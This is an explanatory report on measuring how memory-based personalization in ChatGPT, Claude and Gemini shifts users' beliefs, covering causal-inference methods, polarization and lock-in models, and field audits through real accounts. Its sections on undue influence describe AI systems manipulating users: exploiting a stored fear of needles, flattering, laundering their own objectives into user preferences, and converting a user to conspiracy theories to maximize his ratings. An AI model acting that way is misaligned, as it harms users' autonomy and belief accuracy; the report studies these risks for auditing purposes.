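# Auditing the population-level influence of personalized AI assistants

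## How assistants come to differ from user to user

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot whose answers depend on stored or inferred information about the user. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three have a feature called memory, which keeps information from a user's past conversations and supplies it to the underlying AI model in later ones. Auditing the population-level influence of these products means finding out how they affect the beliefs and habits of their users as a whole. Researchers have plenty of experience testing the underlying models, but they can learn less from those tests when an assistant is personalized, because the model is then only one of several things that determine what a user reads.

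OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, shows two answers to the same request for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposed the skyline at Marina Bay, then Chinatown and its food-stall halls, then a day of gardens or beaches. With memory, it had notes that the user photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. It gave a full day to a bird park and a night safari, warned that the food stalls would suit the user poorly at busy hours, and advised skipping the island of Sentosa unless the user particularly wanted a beach.

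A tester who sends the holiday question to the model with no user attached gets the unpersonalized answer, and could send it a thousand times without seeing a personalized one. The same could happen with a question about vaccines or an election, where the answer matters more than it does for a holiday plan. The effect also appears outside company demonstrations. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had real users ask ChatGPT for dating apps in spring 2025. Some users received apps for queer or Black daters, none of which appeared when the researchers asked the same model directly.

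### How a personalized answer is made

Every assistant runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) fixed by training. Given a stretch of text, the model computes how likely each possible next word fragment is. The software picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats, so a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. The model retains nothing between conversations, so anything about the user has to reach it as text in the context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as memory in files outside the model. Personalization therefore depends mostly on what the provider's software puts in the window before the model starts to write.

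*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) lists what goes into personalizing an assistant. The first item is the system prompt, the instructions on tone and rules that the provider places before every conversation. Much of it is the same for every user, though account settings such as language, location or age can add to it. Next are custom instructions, in which users write what the assistant should take into account and how it should answer.

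The software then adds material from the user's past. This may include a memory summary, which is a set of notes or a running profile that a model has written from earlier conversations. Some systems write the summary while the user chats, and others write it in the background. OpenAI calls its background process "dreaming". In its example, the process takes a note that a user is going to Singapore in July and changes it to the past tense once the trip is over. A memory can therefore change even if the user does nothing, so an auditor who repeats a question a month later may be testing a different profile.

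With retrieval, the software instead searches old chats for passages relevant to the current question and copies them into the context window. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists, then fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Because the results depend on the question, a person's history can strongly affect one answer and have no effect on the next.

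The largest store of personal material is in connected apps such as email, calendars and photo libraries. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains how Google's Gemini handles this material. The model's context window holds a million tokens (word fragments), but a user's mail and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so a separate engine finds relevant pieces and puts a selection of them in the window. When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent email for the booking and checks past reservations to work out what the user likes.

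Venkatachary also lists ways this can go wrong. A user with an upcoming marathon who asks what socks to buy may get only running socks. Someone who bought heavy-metal tickets as a gift for a brother may start getting concert suggestions. The second kind of error complicates an audit because the answer depends on false information about the user. Personal details can also affect answers through web searches. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use remembered details to word a search, so two users' answers can be based on different pages.

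None of these methods changes the model's weights. A provider could also change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Sampson and Bogen report that developers mostly do this for a field of work or a segment of customers, but they consider it conceivable to fine-tune on a single person's messages. That would be harder to inspect than the other methods because no readable text would record it.

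In symbols, the assistant draws an answer A from a probability distribution

P_w(A | S, U, Q)

where w stands for the weights, S for the system prompt, U for everything that the product adds about the user, and Q for the question together with the conversation so far. Most model tests go through the application programming interface (API), the channel by which developers send text to a model from their own programs. An API tester has w and chooses Q. S is whatever the tester writes, since the consumer product's system prompt does not come along, and U is empty. Custom instructions, memory summaries, retrieved chats and connected apps never appear, and neither would weights tuned to one user.

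Memory is available to API customers, but according to Anthropic's developer documentation from late 2025, they had to switch it on and build the storage themselves, so it would hold nothing from anyone's Claude account. A tester can paste in an invented U, but then has to guess what the real product would have selected.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved items. A year later OpenAI added a first version of background synthesis from past chats. The June 2026 system relies on that synthesis, although some users can switch back to the list. As of October 2026, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a memory summary, and a "Sources" display under some answers shows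 chats or emails that contributed. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the display may not show every factor behind a response.

Claude saves memory as separate topics while the user chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for free and paid individual accounts. It excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it always excludes criminal history and immigration status. These exclusions apply only to memory. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats, and a search can presumably reach a conversation on any of these subjects. Anthropic says that users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and that data exports include it. The current version, which the company presented in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide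 what's in it*, extended the same memory to Cowork, a product for longer office tasks.

Google has set different defaults for past chats and connected apps. Memory of past chats was on by default when Google brought the feature to British users in April 2026, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Connecting apps was off by default when Google launched that option as Personal Intelligence in January 2026. By July, the beta was reaching eligible adults worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that Gemini's voice mode can also use both sources.

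A summary that users can read and edit followed in November. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google officially supports it for American adults on a Google AI plan, but *Android Authority*, which ran the story, found it working on a free account abroad. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the official lists to know who has which feature.

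All three products let users ask without personalization, which gives an auditor a baseline for comparison. ChatGPT has unpersonalized temporary chats, Claude's users can pause memory and turn off chat search, and Google offers a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a Gemini answer. Some user context may still remain in these baselines. OpenAI makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off, and a Gemini chat still contains its earlier turns if the user turns off personalization midway. A new account may also contain a user's history, since Anthropic lets users import memories from other assistants and Google introduced the import of whole chat histories in *Make the switch*.

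### What the stored memories contain

Two studies have examined ChatGPT's older list of saved memories in real users' accounts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used records that 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested and donated. The study relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The records showed each time ChatGPT wrote to its memory, with 2,050 such entries from 65 of the 80 people. The researchers searched the user's message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "save". Only 84 messages (4%) contained such a request, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries on its own.

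A keyword search can miss requests, and Dash and colleagues list only English keywords, although most of the donors lived in Europe. A larger study removes much of this doubt. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still classed 95.36% of the entries as automatic, which is within a percentage point of Dash and colleagues' result.

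OpenAI defined saved memories in *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Its current help page also mentions items that ChatGPT saves as useful context. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the active ChatGPT users did not know that the memory list existed.

The evidence on content is weaker, because both studies used a language model to classify it. Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each entry, and it found personal data as the GDPR defines it (information relating to an identifiable person) in 28% of entries and specially protected kinds, such as health or religion, in 7%. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure.

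The labels for psychological content were more reliable, at 93% agreement. According to these labels, 52% of entries recorded something about the user's mind, most often a desire or a goal. One entry noted a fear of failure in major career decisions. These entries are more interesting for a study of influence than a detail like the user's name, which changes little in an answer, because the model can fit its advice to what someone wants or fears.

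Most entries followed from what the user had written. A judge model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, in some cases only because the judge lacked access to a file the user had uploaded. In others, ChatGPT had inferred too much. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

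Zaman and Hoque report finding health information in 41% of entries, but they treat this figure with too little caution. The model that labelled the entries also scored 82% of them as "no risk", a score it was told to use only for text that is general or contains no personal health data. If those scores are right, the true share is at most 18%.

Neither study covers ChatGPT's current default memory system. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 users could no longer see individual memory entries by default and that, as far as they know, the data export had stopped including them. The method behind both findings may therefore have stopped working for ChatGPT just as its memory became more automatic. It should still work for Claude if exports contain what Anthropic says they do.

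### Exposure and influence

Exposure is what the assistant shows a user. Influence is the change in a user's beliefs or habits that the assistant causes, compared with a stated baseline such as the same assistant with memory off, or no assistant at all. A stored note may not change exposure, and a change in exposure may not lead to influence. In the Singapore example, exposure differed a great deal, but memory might have had no influence if the wildlife photographer would have gone to the night safari anyway. An assistant can also have influence without any difference in exposure between users. If it recommended the same three sights to every visitor, it could still greatly change where tourists go.

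Benchmarks and most audits deal with exposure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which testers give to many models in the same way to compare their scores. An audit examines a particular system, preferably as its users see it, to answer a stated question, such as whether it gives men and women different advice about loans. Once answers depend on U, a benchmark score describes the assistant as a user with no history would see it, and auditors have to collect answers from real accounts or realistic imitations of them.

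Measuring influence requires an experiment, or something close to one. Suppose users with memory on hold firmer political views than users with memory off. Memory may have hardened their views, or people with firm views may be more likely to leave memory on. To address the second possibility, researchers can assign memory at random. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, even in traits nobody measured, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The people who stay on the baseline, without memory, are the control group. The gap between the two groups' average views at the end estimates memory's effect.

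Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often express such gaps in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of it. The calculation is

effect in SD = (average with memory − average in the control group) / SD

If views on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, a shift of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Among like-minded people whose views have an SD of only 10, the same shift is 0.5 SD, so an effect can look large because the sample was uniform.

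## What "influence on a population" means when every user gets a different assistant

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a personalized assistant affects people's confidence that a vaccine is safe, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each user, let b be the confidence before the study begins. Let Y(1) be the confidence the user would have at the end with the personalized assistant, and Y(0) the confidence the same user would have at the end under the baseline. The assistant's influence on that user is

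t = Y(1) − Y(0)

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman first used the notation in 1923, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Influence is difficult to measure mostly because each user experiences only one of the two conditions, so nobody can observe t for a single person.

The before-and-after change in a survey differs from the assistant's influence because it can include changes that would have happened without the assistant. If a user's confidence rises from 40 to 55 during the study, but a news campaign would have raised it to 52 anyway, the assistant's influence is only 3 of the 15 points.

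The survey's response scale also matters. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans rate statements from 0 to 100, read an AI response and rate them again. They distinguished a belief switch, where someone changes sides, from a belief shift, where conviction grows or weakens. A person who goes from 60 to 95 would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question both times. If an assistant mostly strengthens what its users already think, a yes-or-no survey would miss most of its influence.

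### The treatment is a rule for producing answers

The notation Y(1) is meant for a single, well-defined treatment, such as the pill that everyone in the treated group of a drug trial takes. This makes it awkward to use for a personalized assistant, whose users all read different texts.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) deals with the same problem in medicine. Patients who undergo an operation get different surgeons, some better than others. Researchers could treat each surgeon as a separate treatment, but they may not know who operated on whom, and a patient who cannot choose the surgeon cares about the average result anyway. VanderWeele and Hernan therefore define a "policy" as the treatment together with whatever rule assigns its versions, even if nobody knows the rule. If researchers assign surgery at random, the difference between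 the group averages estimates the average effect of the policy, without any data on the surgeons.

For an assistant, the version is the answer A that a user gets. The rule that produces A consists of the weights w, the system prompt S and the software that builds U from the user's past. An auditor can estimate the rule's average effect by giving the personalized assistant to a random half of users, without reading any conversations.

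The estimate applies only to the rule as it stood during the study. It also depends on who took part, because different histories produce different answers. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) limits such results to settings where the versions have the same distribution as in the sample. A study of people who mostly ask for help with code would therefore provide little evidence about people who confide in an assistant about an illness, even if both groups use the same product.

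Randomizing the rule also does not reveal which feature of the answers had the effect. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment with a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist calms it down within a few messages, while an internet troll trades insults with it. The experimenter assigned both to the same chatbot, but how much incivility each encountered depended on their own character, which may also shape their views of democracy. Randomization therefore identifies the effect of deploying the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of incivility itself.

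The same would be true of flattery. Users who receive a lot of it probably differed from other users to begin with. Researchers could randomize flattery at a chosen point in the conversation, but a flattering reply may also be longer, warmer or less informative, and any of these differences could have changed the user's mind.

### The choice of baseline

Comparing users who have memory on with users of the same assistant who have it off isolates the effect of memory, because any effect the assistant has on both groups equally cancels out. An auditor can instead compare an assistant with its version before an update, such as a new system prompt. This suits a provider deciding whether to release the update, or a regulator who suspects that someone has altered a product to promote a view. Comparing users with people who have no assistant measures the total effect of having one.

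These comparisons can produce very different estimates of the same product's influence. Suppose average confidence in the vaccine would be 60 with no assistant, 68 with an assistant whose memory is off, and 69 with memory on. The total effect is 9 points and the effect of memory is 1 point. The provider could truthfully report that memory has little effect, even though the product as a whole has shifted public opinion substantially.

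"No assistant" also needs a definition, since people who lose their assistant will look things up elsewhere. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave their control group information cards that favoured one option. The chatbots in the other groups also argued for one side. The comparison therefore measures what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, and a difference of zero would not have meant that the chatbot had no influence.

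In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. This control removes any effect of merely using a chatbot, which was sensible because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots. But it means the study compares discussing a proposal with a chatbot to not discussing it at all. Neither study estimates what would happen if people went back to using search engines and asking friends.

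### Four ways to summarize the effects

Once the auditor has chosen a baseline, every user has a value of t, and the auditor has to summarize millions of these values. In the table, E is the average, Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with higher b tend to have higher t.

| Summary | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
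| Mean effect | E[t] | How far, and in which direction, does the assistant move users on average? |
| Spread of effects | Var(t) | How much do the effects differ between users? |
| Share harmed | P(t < −c) | What share of users lose more than c points? |
| Covariance with prior belief | Cov(b, t) | Do people move further out or closer together? |

The auditor chooses the threshold c. The formula for harm assumes that a lower score is worse, which is reasonable for confidence in a safe vaccine but not for opinions on tax, where people disagree about which direction is harmful.

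For an assistant that gave everyone the same answer, the mean might be an adequate summary. A personalized assistant can push different users in opposite directions, and the mean can then hide almost everything. To see how, suppose that beliefs would not change under the baseline, so that Y(0) = b and the later belief is b + t. Its variance is

Var(b + t) = Var(b) + Var(t) + 2Cov(b, t)

Suppose half of the users hold a view of −1 and half a view of +1, so the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The assistant agrees a little with everyone, and each user moves 10% further out, to −1.1 or +1.1. The mean effect is 0 because the two halves cancel, so an auditor who looked only at the mean would report no influence. But the variance of the shifts, Var(t), is 0.01, and their covariance with the starting views, Cov(b, t), is 0.1, so the variance of views rises to 1 + 0.01 + 2(0.1) = 1.21. The gap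 between the camps grows from 2 to 2.2.

If everyone moves 10% inward instead, the mean effect is still 0 and Var(t) is still 0.01, but the covariance is now −0.1, so the variance falls to 0.81 and the gap to 1.8. If the assistant moves everyone to 0, the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and no disagreement is left.

Variance can rise without the camps moving apart. Suppose that half of the people in each camp move up by 0.46 and half move down by 0.46. These effects are unrelated to prior belief, so the covariance is 0. Var(t) is about 0.21, and the overall variance again comes to 1.21. Opinions within each camp are more scattered, but the camps' averages are still −1 and +1.

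Hewitt and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. After people discussed the proposals with a chatbot, the standard deviation of their views rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed (+0.03). The rise in spread is uncertain, because a difference from the control group at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the discussions had no effect. Participants used an interface built for the study rather than their own accounts, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of memory.

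### When everyone converges

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worry that users' beliefs will converge rather than polarize. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps gathering noisy evidence and combines it with the AI's estimate, which is itself built from the users' beliefs. The users treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own views again each time they consult the AI and grow more confident than the evidence justifies.

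Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means counting the other's belief as fully as one's own. With N − 1 users, everyone becomes locked into a false estimate if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people may give an AI's view less weight as the group behind it grows. The model leaves out conversations between users and outside fact-checking, either of which could break the loop.

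They argue that personalization would merely replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user, but their formula suggests that the change would matter more than that. For a single user with a private AI, the condition for a loop to start becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1. If the two weights are equal, each side has to give the other's belief more weight than its own. This makes a private loop harder to start, although an assistant with memory may adapt strongly to its one user, which would raise λ₁. Private loops could also leave people wrong in different directions. The variance across the population might then stay high, and an auditor watching for convergence would not detect the errors.

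Convergence can also be good, since it is what happens when people learn a fact. Where the true value θ is known, an auditor can check using

average squared error = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − θ)²

The variance shrinks both in a lock-in, where the average stays wrong, and when people learn, where the average moves toward θ. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested a bot designed to help people learn, which adapted its arguments to each person's preferred news sources and rhetorical style. As the title indicates, this kind of personalization can make people's beliefs more accurate. But the researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, whereas a commercial assistant has to work that out itself.

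### What an experiment can and cannot identify

With random assignment, the gap between the groups' averages estimates the mean effect, since E[t] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The covariance with prior belief works the same way, as long as the auditor measured b for everyone at the start:

Cov(b, t) = Cov(b, Y(1)) − Cov(b, Y(0))

The baseline group is essential because people do not answer surveys with perfect consistency. Someone who happens to answer 95 the first time will probably answer a little lower the second time. In before-and-after data this looks like convergence, even if nobody's belief has changed. It happens in both groups, so subtracting the baseline group's change removes it.

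The spread of effects and the share of users harmed are harder to estimate. They depend on how each person's Y(1) and Y(0) are paired, but the experiment yields two lists of final beliefs from different people. Suppose both lists have a standard deviation of 25 points. The assistant may have affected nobody, or it may have made the most confident people the most doubtful and vice versa, in which case the effects could have a standard deviation of up to 50 points. A larger sample would not help distinguish these cases, because the two lists would look the same in both.

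What the auditor can do is work out a range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the narrowest range that the data allow for the share of people harmed. Take a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone accepts the vaccine, and let p₀ and p₁ be the shares who accept it under the baseline and with the personalized assistant. The share who would have accepted it under the baseline but refuse it because of the assistant lies between

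max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If half accept it in both groups, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. Information from before the experiment can narrow it a great deal. Suppose half of the users trusted vaccines at the start, and 90% of them accept the vaccine under the baseline but only 80% do with the assistant. Among the other half, acceptance rises from 10% to 20%. The overall rate is still 50% in both groups, but the share harmed must be between 10% and 20% among the trusting users and between 0 and 10% among the rest. That is 5% to 15% of all users, so the assistant harms at least one user in twenty even though its average effect is zero.

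More background information can narrow the range further but usually cannot reduce it to a single number. That would require everyone with the same measured traits to have the same outcome in at least one of the two conditions. Kallus extends the method to continuous scales, so it also covers harm beyond a threshold, such as 10 points.

An auditor can compare exposure under both conditions by asking the same question from one account, first with memory on and then with it off. Putting the same person through both conditions doesn't work for beliefs, because whatever the person learned in the first month carries over into the second.

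### Memory feeds back into itself

Suppose a user who is slightly worried about the vaccine gets an answer that adds to the worry. The user then asks a more anxious question, the software stores a note about the user's fears, and later answers draw on that note. The first answer has therefore changed the later value of U. As a result, the size of t depends on how long the study lasts, and researchers can't calculate the effect of a year by multiplying the effect of one conversation.

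If the 10% outward move happened every month, the gap of 2 between the two camps would grow to about 5.2 after ten months, whereas adding 0.2 each month would bring it to 4. If the monthly move were 10% inward, the gap would shrink to about 0.7 over the same period. Neither figure is a forecast, since people also hear other views, effects fade, and scales have upper and lower limits.

Nobody yet knows how strong this feedback is in real products. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences. It presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest that feedback can also occur outside the software, because people who act on distorted beliefs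 may end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. For example, someone who has broken with a friend on bad advice no longer has that friend's opinion on the next piece of advice.

Feedback also limits how an auditor can construct the baseline. Turning memory off after six months does not restore the baseline, because the user still holds any beliefs formed in those months. Comparing only users with similar stored notes does not work either, because the notes are partly a result of the assistant's influence, and holding them constant removes some of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

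Fresh and Shin add that memory and system updates both weaken the assumption that everyone in a group encounters the same stable rule. If the memory belongs to a single user, the auditor can treat it as part of the rule. A mid-study update is a bigger problem, because the result then describes a mixture of two products. The provider would have to freeze the product for participants, or at least record who used which version and when.

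### When influence is undue

A large effect is not necessarily bad. A good chemistry teacher has a large mean effect, and students' beliefs converge as they learn. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that people can consent to this, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. The dispute is over what separates acceptable influence from influence that someone should prevent.

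One common answer is to judge influence by its process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments, with manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding. On this view, manipulation is wrong even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this kind of wrong process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which depends on what the person comes to believe or do. The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

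In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed beliefs or behaviour. Counting suspicious phrases is therefore a poor substitute for estimating t, and a large t does not prove manipulation.

Personalization makes the process test harder to apply, because an assistant could manipulate a user with nothing but true statements. If its stored notes show that the user fears needles, it can choose the facts most likely to frighten that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) accepts that selecting accurate information can be manipulative. It would not be a good excuse for a provider to say that every answer has to leave most facts out. The encyclopedia answers arguments of this form with the example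 of a crowded train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other but a man is still wrong to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

Philosophers still do not agree on how to define manipulation. One influential account defines it as hidden influence. That definition covers an assistant that secretly uses a fear it has stored about a user, but it does not cover nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice. An auditor who adopted it would have to pass an assistant that openly nagged its users.

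Another approach is to ask whether users endorse the change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and stress meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. For instance, a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes would welcome an assistant that helped.

But influence can change what a person endorses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe in them. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, every later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has three or more steps, and Bob will end up satisfied.

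Letting a person's initial preferences decide has drawbacks too. A therapy chatbot that served only those preferences might encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. They also found that the same numbers can seem sinister or benign depending on the story used to explain them, so a calculation from b, Y(0) and Y(1) alone cannot show that an influence was undue.

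Sharma and colleagues count an interaction as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own or their actions less consistent with their values. Changing someone's behaviour does not count by itself. Neither does the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars, if a satellite system does the job as well. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes delegating an inquiry from handing over the belief itself, so that the person no longer holds it for reasons of their own.

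These ideas capture the difference between teaching and manipulation fairly well, but they are hard to measure. Users rarely reveal their deeper values in conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations where this potential was moderate or severe, so approval in the moment is evidently a poor guide to whether a conversation carries this risk.

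Hewitt and colleagues avoid asking which direction of opinion change is right by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue and questions experts. Across the policy proposals, the average shifts after talking to a chatbot tended to resemble those in the polls. However, the spread of opinion and the gap between the parties fell in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. An assistant could therefore meet this standard for average shifts while failing it for polarization.

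The standard's proponents acknowledge other weaknesses. Someone has to choose the briefing material for a poll, and a chatbot with better information might be right to move people the other way. Still, the standard shows how an auditor can commit to a test of legitimacy before seeing the results. Without that commitment, people will be tempted to call influence undue whenever they dislike its effects.

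## Audits through real users' accounts

In a field audit, real users ask the assistant predetermined questions through their own accounts and pass the answers to researchers. The provider's software adds the information about each user that it normally would, so the auditor does not have to imitate this step. The audit requires the users' consent, and they decide what to share, but it does not require the provider's help.

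In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users ask 13 questions in spring 2025. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project audited ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users from October 31 to November 3, 2026, leading up to the US midterm elections.

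### The steps of a field audit

The auditor first recruits users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. This gave them enough people in each group to compare them, though an unweighted average over the four groups doesn't describe American users as a whole. The Princeton team chose citizens of Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intention. The researchers didn't give ChatGPT these replies, but used them to check whether its answers leaned toward the user's side.

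The next step is to choose the questions. Everyone has to ask the same ones, with at most the name of a state changed, because otherwise differences in the answers could come from differences in the questions. Political scientists chose Princeton's questions, which covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for given the issue the user cares about most.

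Participants can copy and paste the questions into the chatbot themselves. Those in the 2025 study opened a new chat through a link that also selected the model, pasted in a question, and pasted the answer back into a survey. The method works with any chatbot, but it is slow, and pilot tests showed that people dropped out when there were more than 13 questions. It also allows mistakes. The appendix to the preprint, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, describes a check of 50 ChatGPT conversation links that participants had submitted. Of these, 15 did not work and three led to a different question. In four of the remaining 32, the participant had asked the question in an existing chat, against instructions, and one had substantively incorrect content.

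Participants in the Princeton study instead installed a browser extension, which sent the questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. The extension makes it practical to ask each question four times, but people have to trust the researchers enough to install software with access to their chats.

The answers may contain personal details, so participants need a chance to remove them. In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and the researchers then ran software to remove any remaining sensitive information. Publishing the answers may still be unsafe. In their companion paper on the same 800 users, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues released lists of recommended items but withheld the surrounding text, because the chatbots often used personal details to justify a recommendation.

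The last step is to turn the text into numbers. Recommendations can be counted, but political slant takes judgment, so the Princeton study used two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1. Each rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges saw the four answers to a user's question together, in random order and without labels for the memory setting.

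This blinding may be imperfect. An answer that mentions the user's job, or has a gap where the user deleted something, probably came from a chat with memory on. An auditor could test for this by asking the judges to guess whether memory was on. If they guess well, the auditor could cut such clues from a sample of answers and see whether the ratings change.

### How much answers vary between real accounts

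Nine of the 13 questions in the 2025 study asked for five recommendations each, on subjects from haircuts to credit cards. The other four came from standard benchmarks, two on college medicine and two on everyday ethics. For comparison, the researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

They measured the spread of recommendations in three ways, using 100 responses from each source. The first measure is the number of different items, which can run from 5, if every response lists the same five, to 500. The second is the average share of responses that include each of the five most popular items. The third is the entropy,

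H = −Σ p ln p

where p is an item's share of all the recommendations. H is ln 5, or about 1.61, if every response is the same, and ln 500, or about 6.21, if no item ever repeats. Real accounts produced more varied answers than the API on all nine questions and all three measures. When the question was "What are some companies I might like?", 93% of API answers included Tesla and 91% included Patagonia. In the field, the figures were 35% and 37%.

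On some subjects, however, the answers given to real accounts varied little. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report that of the 387 users who got a usable answer from ChatGPT about what to cook, 378 were told to consider both Italian and Mexican food. When answers did vary, they did not always suit the user. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men.

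Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to reproduce the field results with three kinds of simulated user. For the first, they put a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, before the question. For the second, they searched 478,000 WildChat conversations for those closest in meaning to the question. The third was a short invented profile, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, with five more sentences about the person's life.

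The profiles came closest to matching the variety of answers from real accounts, though they tended to exceed it, while the other two kinds produced less. On one of the medical questions, real users' chatbots gave all four possible answers. Only the profiles came close to that, though their answers were still more concentrated on the correct one.

A simulated audit can match the spread of the responses real users get without matching their content. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues told GPT-4o mini through the API that the user was Black, it recommended the film *Black Panther* every time. In the field, ChatGPT recommended it to only one of 400 real users, half of whom were Black. An auditor who relied on the simulation would have reported a severe stereotype that real users almost never encountered.

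The researchers also gave 514 questions from a benchmark of world knowledge and problem solving to ten simulated users of each kind. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with conversation histories gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain API runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a second batch of ten plain runs would also contain new answers. An answer with a 5% chance on each run has about a 24% chance of being absent from one batch of ten and present in the next.

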